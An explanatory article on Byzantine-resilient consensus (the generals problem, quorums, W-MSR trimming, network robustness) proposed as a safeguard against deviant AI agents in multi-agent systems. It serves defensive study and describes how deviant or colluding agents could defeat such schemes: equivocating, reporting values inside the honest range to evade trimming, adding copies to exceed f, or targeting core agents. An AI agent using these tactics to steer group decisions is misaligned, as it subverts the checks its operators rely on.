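# Byzantine-Resilient Consensus as Protection Against Deviant AI Agents

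## Agreement when some participants may do anything

Byzantine-resilient consensus is a family of methods that let a group reach a common decision even when some members behave arbitrarily. The members may be computers that hold copies of one database, processors in a flight-control system, mobile robots, or programs that act on a language model's output. A member that behaves arbitrarily may fall silent, report false values, give different values to different recipients, or collude with other such members, and the rest of the group does not know which members these are. The theory dates from around 1980. Engineers have since applied it in aircraft and blockchains, and researchers have proposed it as a safety measure for AI systems because a group's decision might still be correct if a few of its agents go wrong. Every guarantee depends on conditions about how many members misbehave, how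 members communicate, and what the others do, and AI agents do not automatically meet those conditions.

### The generals

The problem came out of work on redundant computers, whose processors have to synchronise their clocks or agree on a sensor reading. If all the processors work, they can exchange values and take an average. But a faulty processor may report different times to different neighbours, so that they calculate different averages. In a later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Lamport recalled that before 1980 people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one. In that paper, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed that three are not enough and worked out how many are needed.

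Two years later, the same three researchers retold the problem as a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Several divisions of an army camp around an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals must agree on whether to attack or retreat, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. In a note on the paper, Lamport explained that he chose the story deliberately, because the dining philosophers, a well-known puzzle in computing, had taught him how much attention a good story attracts.

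Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single message. A commanding general sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- IC1: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- IC2: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

To decide as a group, the generals take turns as commander, each sending out his own opinion. All loyal generals then have the same list of opinions and apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

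A Byzantine agent may behave in any way. An honest agent follows the prescribed rule, though it may still be mistaken about the facts. The group has n agents, and f is the largest number of Byzantine agents the rule can tolerate. Agreement means that all honest agents decide the same thing, as in IC1. Validity means that the decision has a required relation to the honest agents' inputs, and IC2 is one version. Liveness means that the honest agents eventually decide. A useful rule needs all three, because agents that wait forever never disagree, and agents that always retreat agree promptly but ignore every input.

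Equivocation means sending different messages to different recipients in the same round. It needs point-to-point links, because over a wireless broadcast all neighbours hear the same false value (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022, *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems*). A round is a step in a synchronous network, where every message arrives within a known time and the next step starts only after that, so an agent can notice that a message is missing. Lamport and colleagues also assume that messages arrive unaltered and that the receiver knows who sent each one, so a traitor cannot tamper with what two other generals tell each other.

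There are two ways to count Byzantine agents. Under the f-total assumption, the whole network contains at most f of them. Under the f-local assumption, each honest agent has at most f Byzantine neighbours, so a large network may contain many more than f if they are spread out. The results below use the f-total count.

### Why three are too few

Suppose there is one traitor among a commander and two lieutenants. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because IC2 requires him to obey a loyal commander. In the second case, the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports "retreat" to Lieutenant 1, who has now received the same messages as in the first case and so attacks again. By the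 same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat, because he heard "retreat" from the commander. The two loyal lieutenants therefore act differently, which violates IC1.

Lamport and colleagues warn readers not to trust informal arguments of this sort, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The rigorous proof by Pease and colleagues covers larger groups and any number of rounds. If n ≤ 3f, one can split the agents into three groups, A, B and C, of at most f members each. In one history, B is Byzantine and the members of C hold the value v. In a second, A is Byzantine and the members of C hold a different value v′. In a third, C is Byzantine and behaves towards A as if it held v and towards B as if it held v′. The false reports in the first two histories can be chosen so that A receives the same messages in the third history as in the first, and B the same as in the second.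 In the third history, A must therefore record v and B must record v′, although both are honest and ought to agree. Further rounds do not help, because the messages each group receives still match those in the earlier history. Agreement with f Byzantine agents therefore needs n ≥ 3f + 1.

Requiring only approximate agreement does not lower this bound. Lamport and colleagues considered loyal generals who must attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he names. If three generals could do this despite one traitor, they could also agree on whether to attack or retreat. The commander would name 1:00 to mean attack and 2:00 to mean retreat. A lieutenant who settled on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. One in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had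 not decided either. Two loyal lieutenants' times are never more than ten minutes apart, so they could not reach opposite decisions. But three generals cannot guarantee agreement on attack or retreat when one is a traitor, so they cannot guarantee approximate agreement either. Agents that settle on a number therefore face the same limit as agents that vote, at least where equivocation is possible.

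### Four participants, worked by hand

Adding a third lieutenant removes the difficulty. The algorithm of Lamport and colleagues takes two rounds for four generals, one of them a traitor. In the first round, the commander sends an order to each lieutenant. In the second, each lieutenant passes on the order he received to the other two. Each lieutenant then has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. A missing message counts as "retreat".

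Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, while Lieutenant 3 is a traitor who tells both colleagues that the order was to retreat. Or suppose the commander is the traitor, sends "attack" to Lieutenants 1 and 2 and "retreat" to Lieutenant 3, and all three lieutenants relay truthfully. The loyal lieutenants then hold these reports:

| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | Direct order | Relayed orders | Decision |
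|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 3 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 2) | attack |

Lieutenant 1 holds the same three reports in both cases, so he cannot tell who the traitor is. He does not need to, because "attack" satisfies the conditions either way. Pease and colleagues stated explicitly that the algorithm need not reveal which processors are faulty. A treacherous commander also cannot prevent agreement by treating each lieutenant differently. If he sends "attack" to one, "retreat" to another and nothing to the third, the missing order counts as "retreat". Each lieutenant then ends up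 with one "attack" and two "retreats", so all three retreat.

For larger f the algorithm is recursive. Each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller run that tolerates f − 1 traitors, and then everyone takes the majority of the reports they receive. If the original commander is Byzantine, at most f − 1 of the 3f or more lieutenants are, so the smaller runs work and all honest lieutenants end up with the same list of reports. If the commander is honest, honest lieutenants outnumber Byzantine ones by at least two to one, so the majority value is the true order.

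The algorithm takes f + 1 rounds, and Lamport and colleagues cite a proof by Fischer and Lynch that every solution needs relays of that length. The number of messages grows quickly with n and f. The last round alone takes (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages, or 3,024 for ten agents and f = 3. Later algorithms need far fewer messages, but the same bound on n applies to them.

### Signatures, networks and delay

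The three-general argument depends on a traitor's ability to misreport what someone else told him, and signatures remove that ability. Suppose that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. A treacherous commander may still send a signed "attack" to one lieutenant and a signed "retreat" to the other. When the lieutenants show each other what they received, both have the same two orders and know that the commander is a traitor, since only he could have signed them. Both then apply the same fixed rule, such as retreating when orders conflict. Lamport and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of countersigning, this method satisfies IC1 and IC2 for any number of traitors.

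Lamport's later note on the 1980 paper gives a stricter requirement of 2f + 1 agents for signed messages. That figure makes sense for a group that then votes on its members' inputs, because signatures can't stop a Byzantine majority from winning a correctly counted vote. Signatures establish who said what, but not whether the signer has been compromised. An AI agent under an attacker's control may still have its own key, and its false statements then carry a valid signature.

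So far, every agent could message every other directly. In a sparser network, messages have to pass through intermediaries, some of which may be Byzantine. In *The Byzantine generals strike again*, Dolev (1982) proved that agreement is possible if and only if f is less than one third of n and less than half of the network's connectivity. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal cuts the network in two, so it must be at least 2f + 1. In *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment* (1981), Dolev had found that the same condition suffices even if the agents do not know the layout of the network.

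His counterexample has four agents, x, y, u and w, where x and y can reach each other only through u or w. Four agents are enough to tolerate one traitor, but the network's connectivity is only two. If u or w is Byzantine, it can alter the messages it relays so that x and y always get different values. Neither x nor y can tell which intermediary to believe, even if they know that one of the two is the traitor. With connectivity 2f + 1, any two agents are joined by 2f + 1 separate paths. An honest sender sends a copy of its message along each path. The Byzantine agents can spoil at most f copies, so at least f + 1 arrive intact. The receiver accepts a value once it has f + 1 matching copies from separate paths.

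Signatures also help here, because it is then enough for the honest agents to stay connected among themselves. If agents only average their neighbours' values and relay nothing, the network needs a different property, r-robustness.

Message delays can also prevent agreement. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that if messages may take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision, even when only one agent may crash and none of them lies. The result does not rule out protocols that make some assumption about timing, or that reach a decision with probability 1 instead of with certainty.

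### Quorums

Designers of practical systems usually insist on agreement at all times and give up guaranteed liveness when network conditions are bad. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented an influential protocol of this kind for replicated services. Earlier algorithms either assumed synchronous rounds or ran too slowly for practical use. In protocols in this tradition, an agent accepts a decision only after it sees a required number of matching votes, called a quorum.

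With n = 3f + 1 agents, the usual quorum is 2f + 1. Two quorums have 4f + 2 places in total, but there are only 3f + 1 agents, so at least f + 1 agents belong to both. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. An honest agent does not vote for two conflicting decisions, so they cannot both reach a quorum. For example, with 100 agents and f = 33, a quorum takes 67 votes and any two quorums share at least 34 agents. Pease and colleagues use an early form of this argument in the 1980 proof, where they observe that two sets with more than (n + f)/2 members each must share more than f members.

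Larger quorums would overlap more but put liveness at risk, because the Byzantine agents may refuse to vote and the remaining 2f + 1 would then have to reach a quorum on their own.

The protection stops once the actual number of Byzantine agents exceeds f. For example, if two of four agents are Byzantine and the quorum is three, those two can vote for plan X in messages to one honest agent and for plan Y in messages to the other. If the honest agents vote for X and Y respectively, each counts three votes for its own plan, and they act on conflicting decisions. If the Byzantine agents stay silent, the honest ones never reach a quorum.

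### From generals to AI agents

The mathematics also applies to AI agents once its terms are translated. The generals correspond to agents, which may be copies of a language model that share a task, robots that coordinate their movements, or machines that jointly train one model. Their inputs are answers, measurements or updates to the model's parameters. The group must agree on an answer, a number or whether to permit an action, rather than on a battle plan. The traitor corresponds to a deviant agent, an AI agent whose behaviour departs from what the group is meant to do.

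An agent can become deviant because an attacker hijacks it, because it malfunctions, or because its values change after deployment. The older literature covers hijacking and malfunction directly. Castro and Liskov's *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* names software bugs, operator mistakes and malicious attacks as causes of Byzantine faults. Lamport and colleagues mention a perfectly good processor in the hands of a human who wants to disrupt the system, which is close to an agent whose model is intact but whose instructions come from an attacker. These papers describe nothing like a change of values, which could come from further training or from what an agent reads from other agents. The definition of a Byzantine fault still covers such a change because it refers only to behaviour.

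The cause of a fault still matters when someone has to estimate f. Pirani and colleagues give the example of a network in which a single agent links two halves. A random fault hits that agent with probability 1/n, whereas an attacker who knows the network will target it. The theorems above hold wherever the Byzantine agents are, so they also cover the targeted attack, provided there are at most f Byzantine agents in total. But a designer who derives f from the rate of accidental failures will set it too low if anyone has a reason to attack.

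### Agreement is different from being right

A group can satisfy every condition so far and still decide badly. Lamport and colleagues discuss a missile defence system whose processors all depend on one radar. If the radar supplies meaningless readings, a solution to the generals' problem ensures only that every processor uses the same meaningless reading. They recommend using several radars, but the processors still need to agree on how to use the readings.

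"The Byzantine Generals Problem" also requires that a few traitors cannot make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but it does not define a bad plan. It argues instead that under majority voting a small number of traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither plan can be called bad. This argument is reasonable when both plans are defensible, but much weaker when the question has a correct answer, because an even split then means that half the honest agents are wrong. Traitors can also block a large honest majority when they make up nearly a third of the group. Suppose 33 of 100 agents are Byzantine and all vote for the same wrong answer. If 50 of the 67 honest agents are right and 17 share that wrong answer, the vote is tied at 50 to 50. The correct answer wins only if at least 51 honest agents, about 76% of them, are right.

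### What the guarantees take for granted

The guarantees rest on four assumptions that a group of AI agents may break.

- A known bound f. Dolev explains why the rules cannot do without one. Suppose an agent finds that the message it received from z differs from what everybody else claims to have received. It cannot conclude that z is faulty, because z and the agent itself might be the only reliable members of the network. Only a limit on the number of faulty members rules this out, and if the true number exceeds the limit, the agent's decision no longer carries any guarantee.
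- Fixed membership. Dolev assumes that every processor knows who belongs to the network. A group of ten agents tolerates three Byzantine ones. If an attacker adds five agents of its own, the group has fifteen members and tolerates only four. Software agents are easy to copy, so someone has to control who may join.
- Honest agents that execute the rule exactly and stay honest. A loyal general, by definition, carries out his algorithm correctly. Conventional software that takes the majority of three reports does so every time, but a language model with the same instruction in its prompt may miscount or be talked out of it. Any agent that departs from the rule halfway through counts towards f, whatever it did before.
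- Honest inputs worth agreeing on. Validity ties the decision to what the honest agents put in, and it is worth no more than those inputs.

Collusion is missing from this list because the theory already allows for it. In the impossibility proof, a group of Byzantine agents acts as one. In the algorithm with signatures, Lamport and colleagues let traitors forge one another's signatures so that they can collude. The bound n ≥ 3f + 1 therefore holds even when the f Byzantine agents share all their secrets and coordinate all their messages.

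Correlated deviation is dangerous when it includes agents that the designer had counted as honest. Suppose each of ten agents has a 5% chance of becoming deviant. If these chances are independent, four or more agents deviate together about once in a thousand runs, so a rule that tolerates three deviant agents (f = 3) nearly always holds. If all ten run the same model and the same input makes them all deviate, the rule fails once in twenty runs. Honest agents may also follow the protocol but share a mistake, which corrupts the inputs without adding to the number of deviant agents.

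Engineers had the same problem with ordinary software, where one bug can affect every copy of a program at once. A commentary on Castro and Liskov's protocol, also titled *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), describes the standard remedy, N-version programming. Separate teams write different programs to the same specification so that no single error affects more than a third of the copies. The commentary calls the method difficult and not always effective, because many developers tend to make similar mistakes.

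## Averaging after discarding the extremes: the W-MSR rule

The protocols in the previous section end in one exact decision, and their agents relay messages for one another across the network. Many groups need neither. Robots that must meet at one point, or sensors that must settle on one temperature, can start from different values and move closer together each round, using only what their neighbours report. Agreement then means that the honest agents' values converge on one number, and validity means that those values never leave the honest range, the interval between the lowest and highest honest starting values. The best-known rule for this task is W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), under which each agent discards the most extreme values it receives and averages the rest.

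### One agent that never moves

If no agent deviates, plain averaging is enough. In every round, each agent replaces its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values, and in a connected network all the values converge. But Pirani and colleagues point out that a single deviant agent can draw all the others to its own value by never changing it.

Suppose five agents are all linked to one another, and each honest agent updates its value to the plain average of all five. The four honest agents start at 10, 12, 14 and 20, and the deviant reports 100 in every round. After one round, every honest agent holds 156/5 = 31.2. The honest average starts at 14, which is 86 below the deviant's value, and each round shrinks that gap by a fifth. The honest agents reach about 90.8 after ten rounds and 99.0 after twenty. A larger group only slows this down. With 99 honest agents and one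 deviant, the gap still shrinks toward zero, by 1% per round.

No rule can remove a deviant's influence entirely. An agent can lie about its starting value and then follow the rule faithfully, and the others cannot detect the lie because they don't know the true value. Pirani and colleagues conclude that honest agents generally cannot compute the average of everyone's starting values, or any other function of them, exactly. This is why validity requires only that honest agents reach some common value within the honest range.

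### From approximate agreement to W-MSR

Dolev, Lynch and three colleagues proposed a remedy in 1986, in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, for networks in which every agent is linked to every other. Each agent drops the f smallest and f largest values it has received, a step called trimming, and computes its next value from the rest. Later researchers generalised the method into the mean-subsequence-reduced (MSR) family, whose members differ in which of the remaining values they average.

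Control engineers had a related problem with vehicles and sensors, whose networks are usually sparse. LeBlanc and Koutsoukos (2012), in *Low Complexity Resilient Consensus in Networked Multi Agent Systems with Adversaries*, combined trimming with the averaging method common in their field, in which an agent moves continuously towards its neighbours' values. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, then analysed W-MSR, which works in separate rounds. In each round, an honest agent does the following:

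1. It sends its value to its neighbours and sorts the values it receives from them.
2. Among the values higher than its own, it discards the f highest, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the values lower than its own.
3. It moves to a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

In symbols, agent i moves from x_i(t) to

x_i(t + 1) = w_ii x_i(t) + Σ w_ij x_j(t),

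where the sum runs over the neighbours j whose values survived step 2. The weights add up to 1, and each is at least some fixed positive number α, so no surviving value loses all its influence. With f = 0 the rule is plain averaging.

An agent that follows W-MSR needs to know f and its neighbours' current values. It does not need to know the network's layout, remember earlier rounds or work out which agents are deviant.

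The table shows one round of W-MSR for the same five agents, with f = 1 and equal weights.

| Own value | Received | Discarded | Averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12, 14, 20, 100 | 100 | 10, 12, 14, 20 | 14 |
| 12 | 10, 14, 20, 100 | 10, 100 | 12, 14, 20 | 15.3 |
| 14 | 10, 12, 20, 100 | 10, 100 | 12, 14, 20 | 15.3 |
| 20 | 10, 12, 14, 100 | 10, 100 | 12, 14, 20 | 15.3 |

The agent that starts at 10 has no lower values to discard, so it averages four numbers while the others average three. The gap between the lowest and highest honest values falls from 10 to 1.3 in one round. If the deviant keeps reporting 100, the lowest agent's value rises from 14 to 15 and then to 15.25, and the group settles at 15.3.

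Although everyone discards the deviant's value, it still has some influence. By reporting a very high or very low value, it decides which honest values the others discard along with its own. The honest starting values average 14, and if the deviant had reported −100 instead, the group would have settled at 12. A deviant that reports values inside the honest range avoids the filter altogether.

### Why honest values stay in the honest range

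Let m and M be the lowest and highest honest values at the start of a round. Each honest agent is assumed to have at most f Byzantine neighbours, and only they can send it values above M, so it receives at most f such values. Its own value is at most M, so the agent discards all of them when it removes the f highest values above its own. By the same argument, it discards every value below m. The remaining values lie between m and M, and so does their average. From round to round, M therefore never rises and m never falls.

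The argument applies to each recipient separately, so it holds even if Byzantine agents equivocate. It requires only the f-local assumption, whatever the network's layout. But f must be large enough. With two immovable agents at 100 and f still set to 1, each honest agent discards one report of 100 and keeps the other in every round, so the group drifts to 100, as it does under plain averaging.

Consensus requires the honest agents to agree on a value as well as stay in range. Agents that never change their values could stay in range without ever agreeing. Whether the honest agents reach agreement depends on the network.

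### Why connectivity is not enough

Protocols with relays need only n ≥ 3f + 1 agents and a connectivity of at least 2f + 1. These conditions are not enough for W-MSR. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives a counterexample made of two tightly knit groups.

In an example with ten agents, A1 to A5 all have links to one another, as do B1 to B5, and each A agent also has a link to the B agent with the same number. Every A agent starts at 0 and every B agent at 1, and all ten use W-MSR with f = 1. A1 receives four 0s from its own group and a 1 from B1. That 1 is the only value higher than its own, so A1 discards it and stays at 0. B1 likewise discards the 0 from A1 and stays at 1. The other pairs do the same in every round, so the two groups never agree, even though all ten agents are honest.

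The network's connectivity is five, so a protocol with relays could tolerate two Byzantine agents. W-MSR stalls even with no Byzantine agents, because each agent receives so few values from the other group that it discards them all. Adding members to both groups raises the connectivity to n/2, but W-MSR still fails.

Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, found the same weakness in hypercubes, a common layout for parallel computers. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 agents and a connectivity of ten. If it is divided in half along one dimension, each agent has only one link to the other half, so trimming with f = 1 can stall.

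### Robustness

The network property that matters is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The two groups together need not include every agent.

If the two groups in the ten-agent network are the A agents and the B agents, every agent has exactly one neighbour outside its own group, so the network is only 1-robust. Five fully connected agents are 3-robust, because the smaller of any two disjoint groups has at most two members, each with at least three neighbours outside the group. More generally, Usevitch and Panagou (2017) note in *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* that n fully connected agents are n/2-robust, rounded up, and that no network of n agents can be more robust.

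W-MSR reaches agreement under the f-local assumption if the network is (2f + 1)-robust. While the highest honest value, M, differs from the lowest, m, the honest agents holding M and those holding m form two disjoint groups. By robustness, some agent in one of these groups has at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside its group. If that agent holds M, at least f + 1 of those neighbours are honest and hold lower values, because at most f are Byzantine. The agent discards at most f lower values, so at least one remains and brings its average below M. No honest agent below M can return to M, because its average always includes its own lower value. One of the two groups therefore loses a member in every round until it is empty, and the range of honest values has then narrowed. A full proof must also show that these steps do not become vanishingly small, which is why each weight must be at least α.

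(r, s)-robustness asks how many such well-connected members there are. A network is (r, s)-robust if, for any two disjoint non-empty groups, at least one of these conditions holds:

- Every member of one group has r or more neighbours outside that group.
- Every member of the other group has r or more neighbours outside its group.
- The two groups together contain at least s members with r or more neighbours outside their own group.

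With s = 1 this is the same as r-robustness.

The control literature calls deviants that cannot equivocate malicious agents. As Usevitch and Panagou summarise the result, W-MSR works against f-total malicious agents if and only if the network is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust. A malicious agent sends everyone the same value in each round, so one can place it inside or outside a group like any other agent. An agent in the highest group with f + 1 neighbours outside it then receives at least f + 1 lower values, whether or not their senders are honest, and at least one of those values survives the discarding. If there are f + 1 such agents, at least one of them is honest.

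Three fully connected agents are (2, 2)-robust, so two honest agents can agree despite one deviant if it must send both the same value. If the deviant can equivocate, agreement can fail, as in the three-general problem. Suppose the honest agents hold 0 and 1, and the deviant reports −1 to the first and 2 to the second. Each honest agent then discards both values it receives and keeps its own.

### When deviants equivocate

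Pirani and colleagues report that a 2f-robust network may not be enough. For example, suppose an eleventh agent, Z, joins the ten-agent network and is linked to all the others. Each A or B agent now has two neighbours outside its group, and the network is 2-robust. Suppose also that Z is Byzantine, the A agents hold 0 and the B agents hold 1. Z reports −1 to every A agent and 2 to every B agent. A1 discards the 1 from B1 and the −1 from Z, B1 discards the 0 from A1 and the 2 from Z, and again neither group's values change. This network is also (2, 2)-robust, so Z could not have kept the groups apart if it had to send the same value to all ten agents.

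On the other hand, (2f + 1)-robustness is more than some networks need. Four fully connected agents are only 2-robust, yet trimming tolerates one equivocating agent among them. Vaidya and colleagues found the exact condition for f-total agents that may equivocate. Divide all the agents into four sets:

- F, which has at most f members and may be empty
- L, which has at least one member
- R, which has at least one member
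- C, which holds everyone else and may be empty

For every such division, some member of L must have at least f + 1 incoming links from C and R together, or some member of R must have at least f + 1 incoming links from C and L together.

Their proof that this condition is necessary generalises what Z did. Suppose a division breaks the condition. Let the agents in F be Byzantine, and let everyone in L hold m, everyone in R hold a higher value M, and everyone in C hold something in between. The agents in F report a value below m to L and a value above M to R. A member of L now sees at most f values above m, from C and R, and at most f values below m, from F, and cannot tell which came from Byzantine agents. Moving below m would take it out of the honest range if the low values are false, and moving above m would if the high values are false. It must therefore stay at m, and members of R must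 stay at M for the same reason. The next round starts from the same values, so L and R never agree.

This argument covers every rule that always keeps honest agents in the honest range and computes an agent's next value only from its current value and the values it has just received, so a cleverer average would not help. The condition also implies that the group needs more than 3f agents, as in the generals' problem, and that when f is at least 1, every agent needs at least 2f + 1 incoming links. If workers communicate only with one coordinator, the group therefore cannot tolerate even one Byzantine agent, because each worker has only one incoming link.

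Vaidya and colleagues also prove that the condition is sufficient for a simple trimmed average, in which each agent drops the f highest and f lowest values it receives, regardless of its own value. The proof splits the honest agents at the midpoint of their range. The condition ensures that the influence of one half spreads to the other, first to agents with f + 1 links from that half, then to agents with f + 1 links from the enlarged set, and so on until it reaches everyone. If this takes l rounds, the range shrinks to at most 1 − α^l/2 of its former length. In the five-agent example, α is 1/3 and one round is enough, so the range shrinks by at least a sixth per round. This is a worst-case bound, and the range may shrink much faster in practice.

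The results so far depend on three things: where the deviants may be, whether they can equivocate, and what the network looks like.

| Limit on deviants | Equivocation | Condition on the network | Status of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-local | allowed | (2f + 1)-robust | sufficient for W-MSR |
| f-total | impossible | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | necessary and sufficient for W-MSR |
| f-total | allowed | the condition of Vaidya and colleagues | necessary for any such rule, sufficient for their trimmed average |

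All three assume synchronous rounds. If messages may take arbitrarily long, an agent cannot wait for every neighbour, because a Byzantine one may never reply. Vaidya and colleagues report that the number of links in their condition then rises from f + 1 to 2f + 1, that each agent needs at least 3f + 1 incoming links, and that n must exceed 5f. To tolerate three Byzantine agents, a group needs at least sixteen members instead of ten. Part II of *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) covers this case in more detail.

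### Building a robust network

A designer who can choose the links can use a simple method to extend an r-robust network. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the network stays r-robust if the designer adds an agent and links it to any r or more existing members. This works because a new agent in a group on its own has at least r neighbours outside that group. If it joins a group with older members, those members still have all the outside neighbours they had before.

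Suppose a designer wants 100 agents to tolerate f = 3, which requires a 7-robust network. Thirteen fully connected agents are 7-robust and have 78 links. Each of the other 87 agents then needs seven links to agents already in the network, which brings the total to 687. Connecting every pair of agents would take 4,950 links.

Another option is the core network of Vaidya and colleagues, in which 2f + 1 core agents are all linked to each other and every other agent is linked to each of them. For 100 agents and f = 3, this takes 672 links. The network satisfies their condition, but it relies on the f-total assumption, and an attacker would know which seven agents to target. If the attacker controls four of them, every agent outside the core has a Byzantine majority among its neighbours.

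Usevitch and Panagou spread the load more evenly by arranging the agents in a ring, where each agent receives values from the k agents before it. The network's robustness is then at least k/2, rounded up, however many agents it has. It is therefore guaranteed to reach 2f + 1 if each agent has 4f + 1 incoming links, or thirteen for f = 3. Fewer may not be enough, since Vaidya and colleagues found that a similar ring with only 2f + 1 links per agent fails for seven agents and f = 2. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) addresses how few links are needed to reach the highest robustness possible for a given number of agents.

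Nobody designs the links in some networks, and there the two-group example turns out to be unusual. Suppose each possible link exists with the same probability p, independently of the others. Zhang and colleagues prove that, as n grows, these networks become r-robust at the same threshold at which they become r-connected:

p = (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n.

For 1,000 agents and f = 1, where r = 3, the threshold is about 1.1%, or roughly eleven neighbours per agent. The theorem describes the limit for very large networks, so this figure is only a guide.

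They obtain a similar result for preferential attachment, in which newcomers tend to link to members that already have many links. If the initial network is r-robust and each newcomer makes r links, the network grows by the construction above and so remains r-robust.

Networks based on distance are less reliable. If agents stand along a line and communicate only within a fixed range, robustness is at least half the connectivity, rounded down, and equals the connectivity if the line is more than three times as long as the range. This does not hold on a plane. Two clusters of robots can stand just close enough for each robot to reach one partner in the other cluster, which recreates the two-group network. Software agents may form a similar pattern if they work in teams that exchange many messages internally and few with other teams. The random models offer little reassurance about such teams,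 because they assume that links form regardless of team.

### Checking a network that already exists

The robustness of an existing network is hard to determine, because showing that it is r-robust requires checking that every pair of disjoint, non-empty groups contains at least one agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Ten agents allow 28,501 such pairs, and thirty allow about 100 trillion. A single pair without such an agent shows that the network is not r-robust, and anyone can check that pair quickly.

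Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete for every r ≥ 2. The case r = 1 is easy, because a network is 1-robust exactly when it is connected. For larger r, no known method is fast for every network, and most computer scientists expect that none exists, because they believe P ≠ NP. Approximation is also hard. A network fails to be robust when it contains two groups in which no member has more than a small number of outside neighbours. Unless P = NP, no fast method can find the smallest number for which such groups exist to within a factor of less than two.

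An exhaustive check is still feasible for small networks. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) applied trimming to language-model agents and tested their own network against the condition of Vaidya and colleagues by listing every possible division. The condition held for up to four Byzantine agents and failed for five. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2019) turns the robustness check into an optimisation problem for existing solvers. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) instead seeks robot networks whose robustness follows from how they are built, so the robustness does not have to be checked.

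A designer who can choose the links should therefore use a construction that has been proven robust. If links change over time, an earlier check may no longer apply, although the network does not have to be robust at every moment. Pirani and colleagues describe work on robot flocks in which the network only had to be (2f + 1)-robust when all the links that occurred within a bounded period were combined.

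### Relays and changing links

W-MSR needs denser networks than the older protocols because agents use only the values their direct neighbours report for themselves. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) studies an intermediate case, in which agents relay values over up to l links, or hops, before trimming. It assumes that the deviants are f-total and cannot equivocate.

The two-group network shows how relays help. With two hops, A1 still receives B1's value directly. It also receives the values of B2, B3, B4 and B5 by two routes each. B2's value, for example, arrives through B1 and through A2. If f = 1, A1 must allow for one agent that falsified everything it sent or relayed. No single agent is on all the routes by which the value 1 arrives, so A1 can no longer discard every 1 as the possible work of one deviant. It moves up from 0, and the groups begin to converge without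 any new links. Relaying requires more messages, and each agent has to track the route each value took. If messages can travel any number of hops, agents can use the protocols from the previous section.

Two papers from 2025 loosen the requirement that the whole network be robust from the start. In *Active Secure Neighbor Selection in Multi-Agent Systems with Byzantine Attacks* (2025), agents rebuild their links during an attack. One simulation has two Byzantine agents, so W-MSR would need a 5-robust network, but the network is only 1-robust. W-MSR fails to bring the honest agents to agreement on this network even without an attack. Just cutting off the Byzantine agents also fails, because removing one of them separates two honest agents from the rest. With the new method, the honest agents form other links and reach agreement. This result comes from a simulation of one particular network,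 and the method is useful only where agents are free to choose new partners.

*Partial Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus in Time-Varying Graphs* (2025) studies networks with changing links, in which followers should adopt the leaders' value. Its method finds the followers it can protect at a given moment, even when it can't protect them all. The leaders start out marked, and a follower becomes marked once it has at least 2f + 1 marked neighbours. The paper proves that the marked followers, together with the leaders and any Byzantine agents, form a network with a strong kind of (2f + 1)-robustness, even if the Byzantine agents falsely claim to be marked. This means that every group of marked honest followers has a member with at least 2f + 1 neighbours outside the group. Finding these followers takes only a few rounds of messages, whereas testing ordinary robustness requires considering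 every pair of groups.

### Agreeing on several quantities at once

W-MSR sorts values from low to high, so each value must be a single number. A position on a map has two numbers, and a machine-learning model may have billions of parameters. W-MSR can be applied to each number separately. In a (2f + 1)-robust network, the honest agents then still agree, and each number stays within the range of the honest agents' values for that number, but the combination may be one that no honest agent would accept.

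Suppose three honest agents are dividing a budget among three projects. Each wants to give everything to a different project, so they propose (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The honest proposals for each project range from 0 to 1, so the plan (0, 0, 0) is within range for every project, even though it spends nothing and all three honest agents wanted to spend the whole budget.

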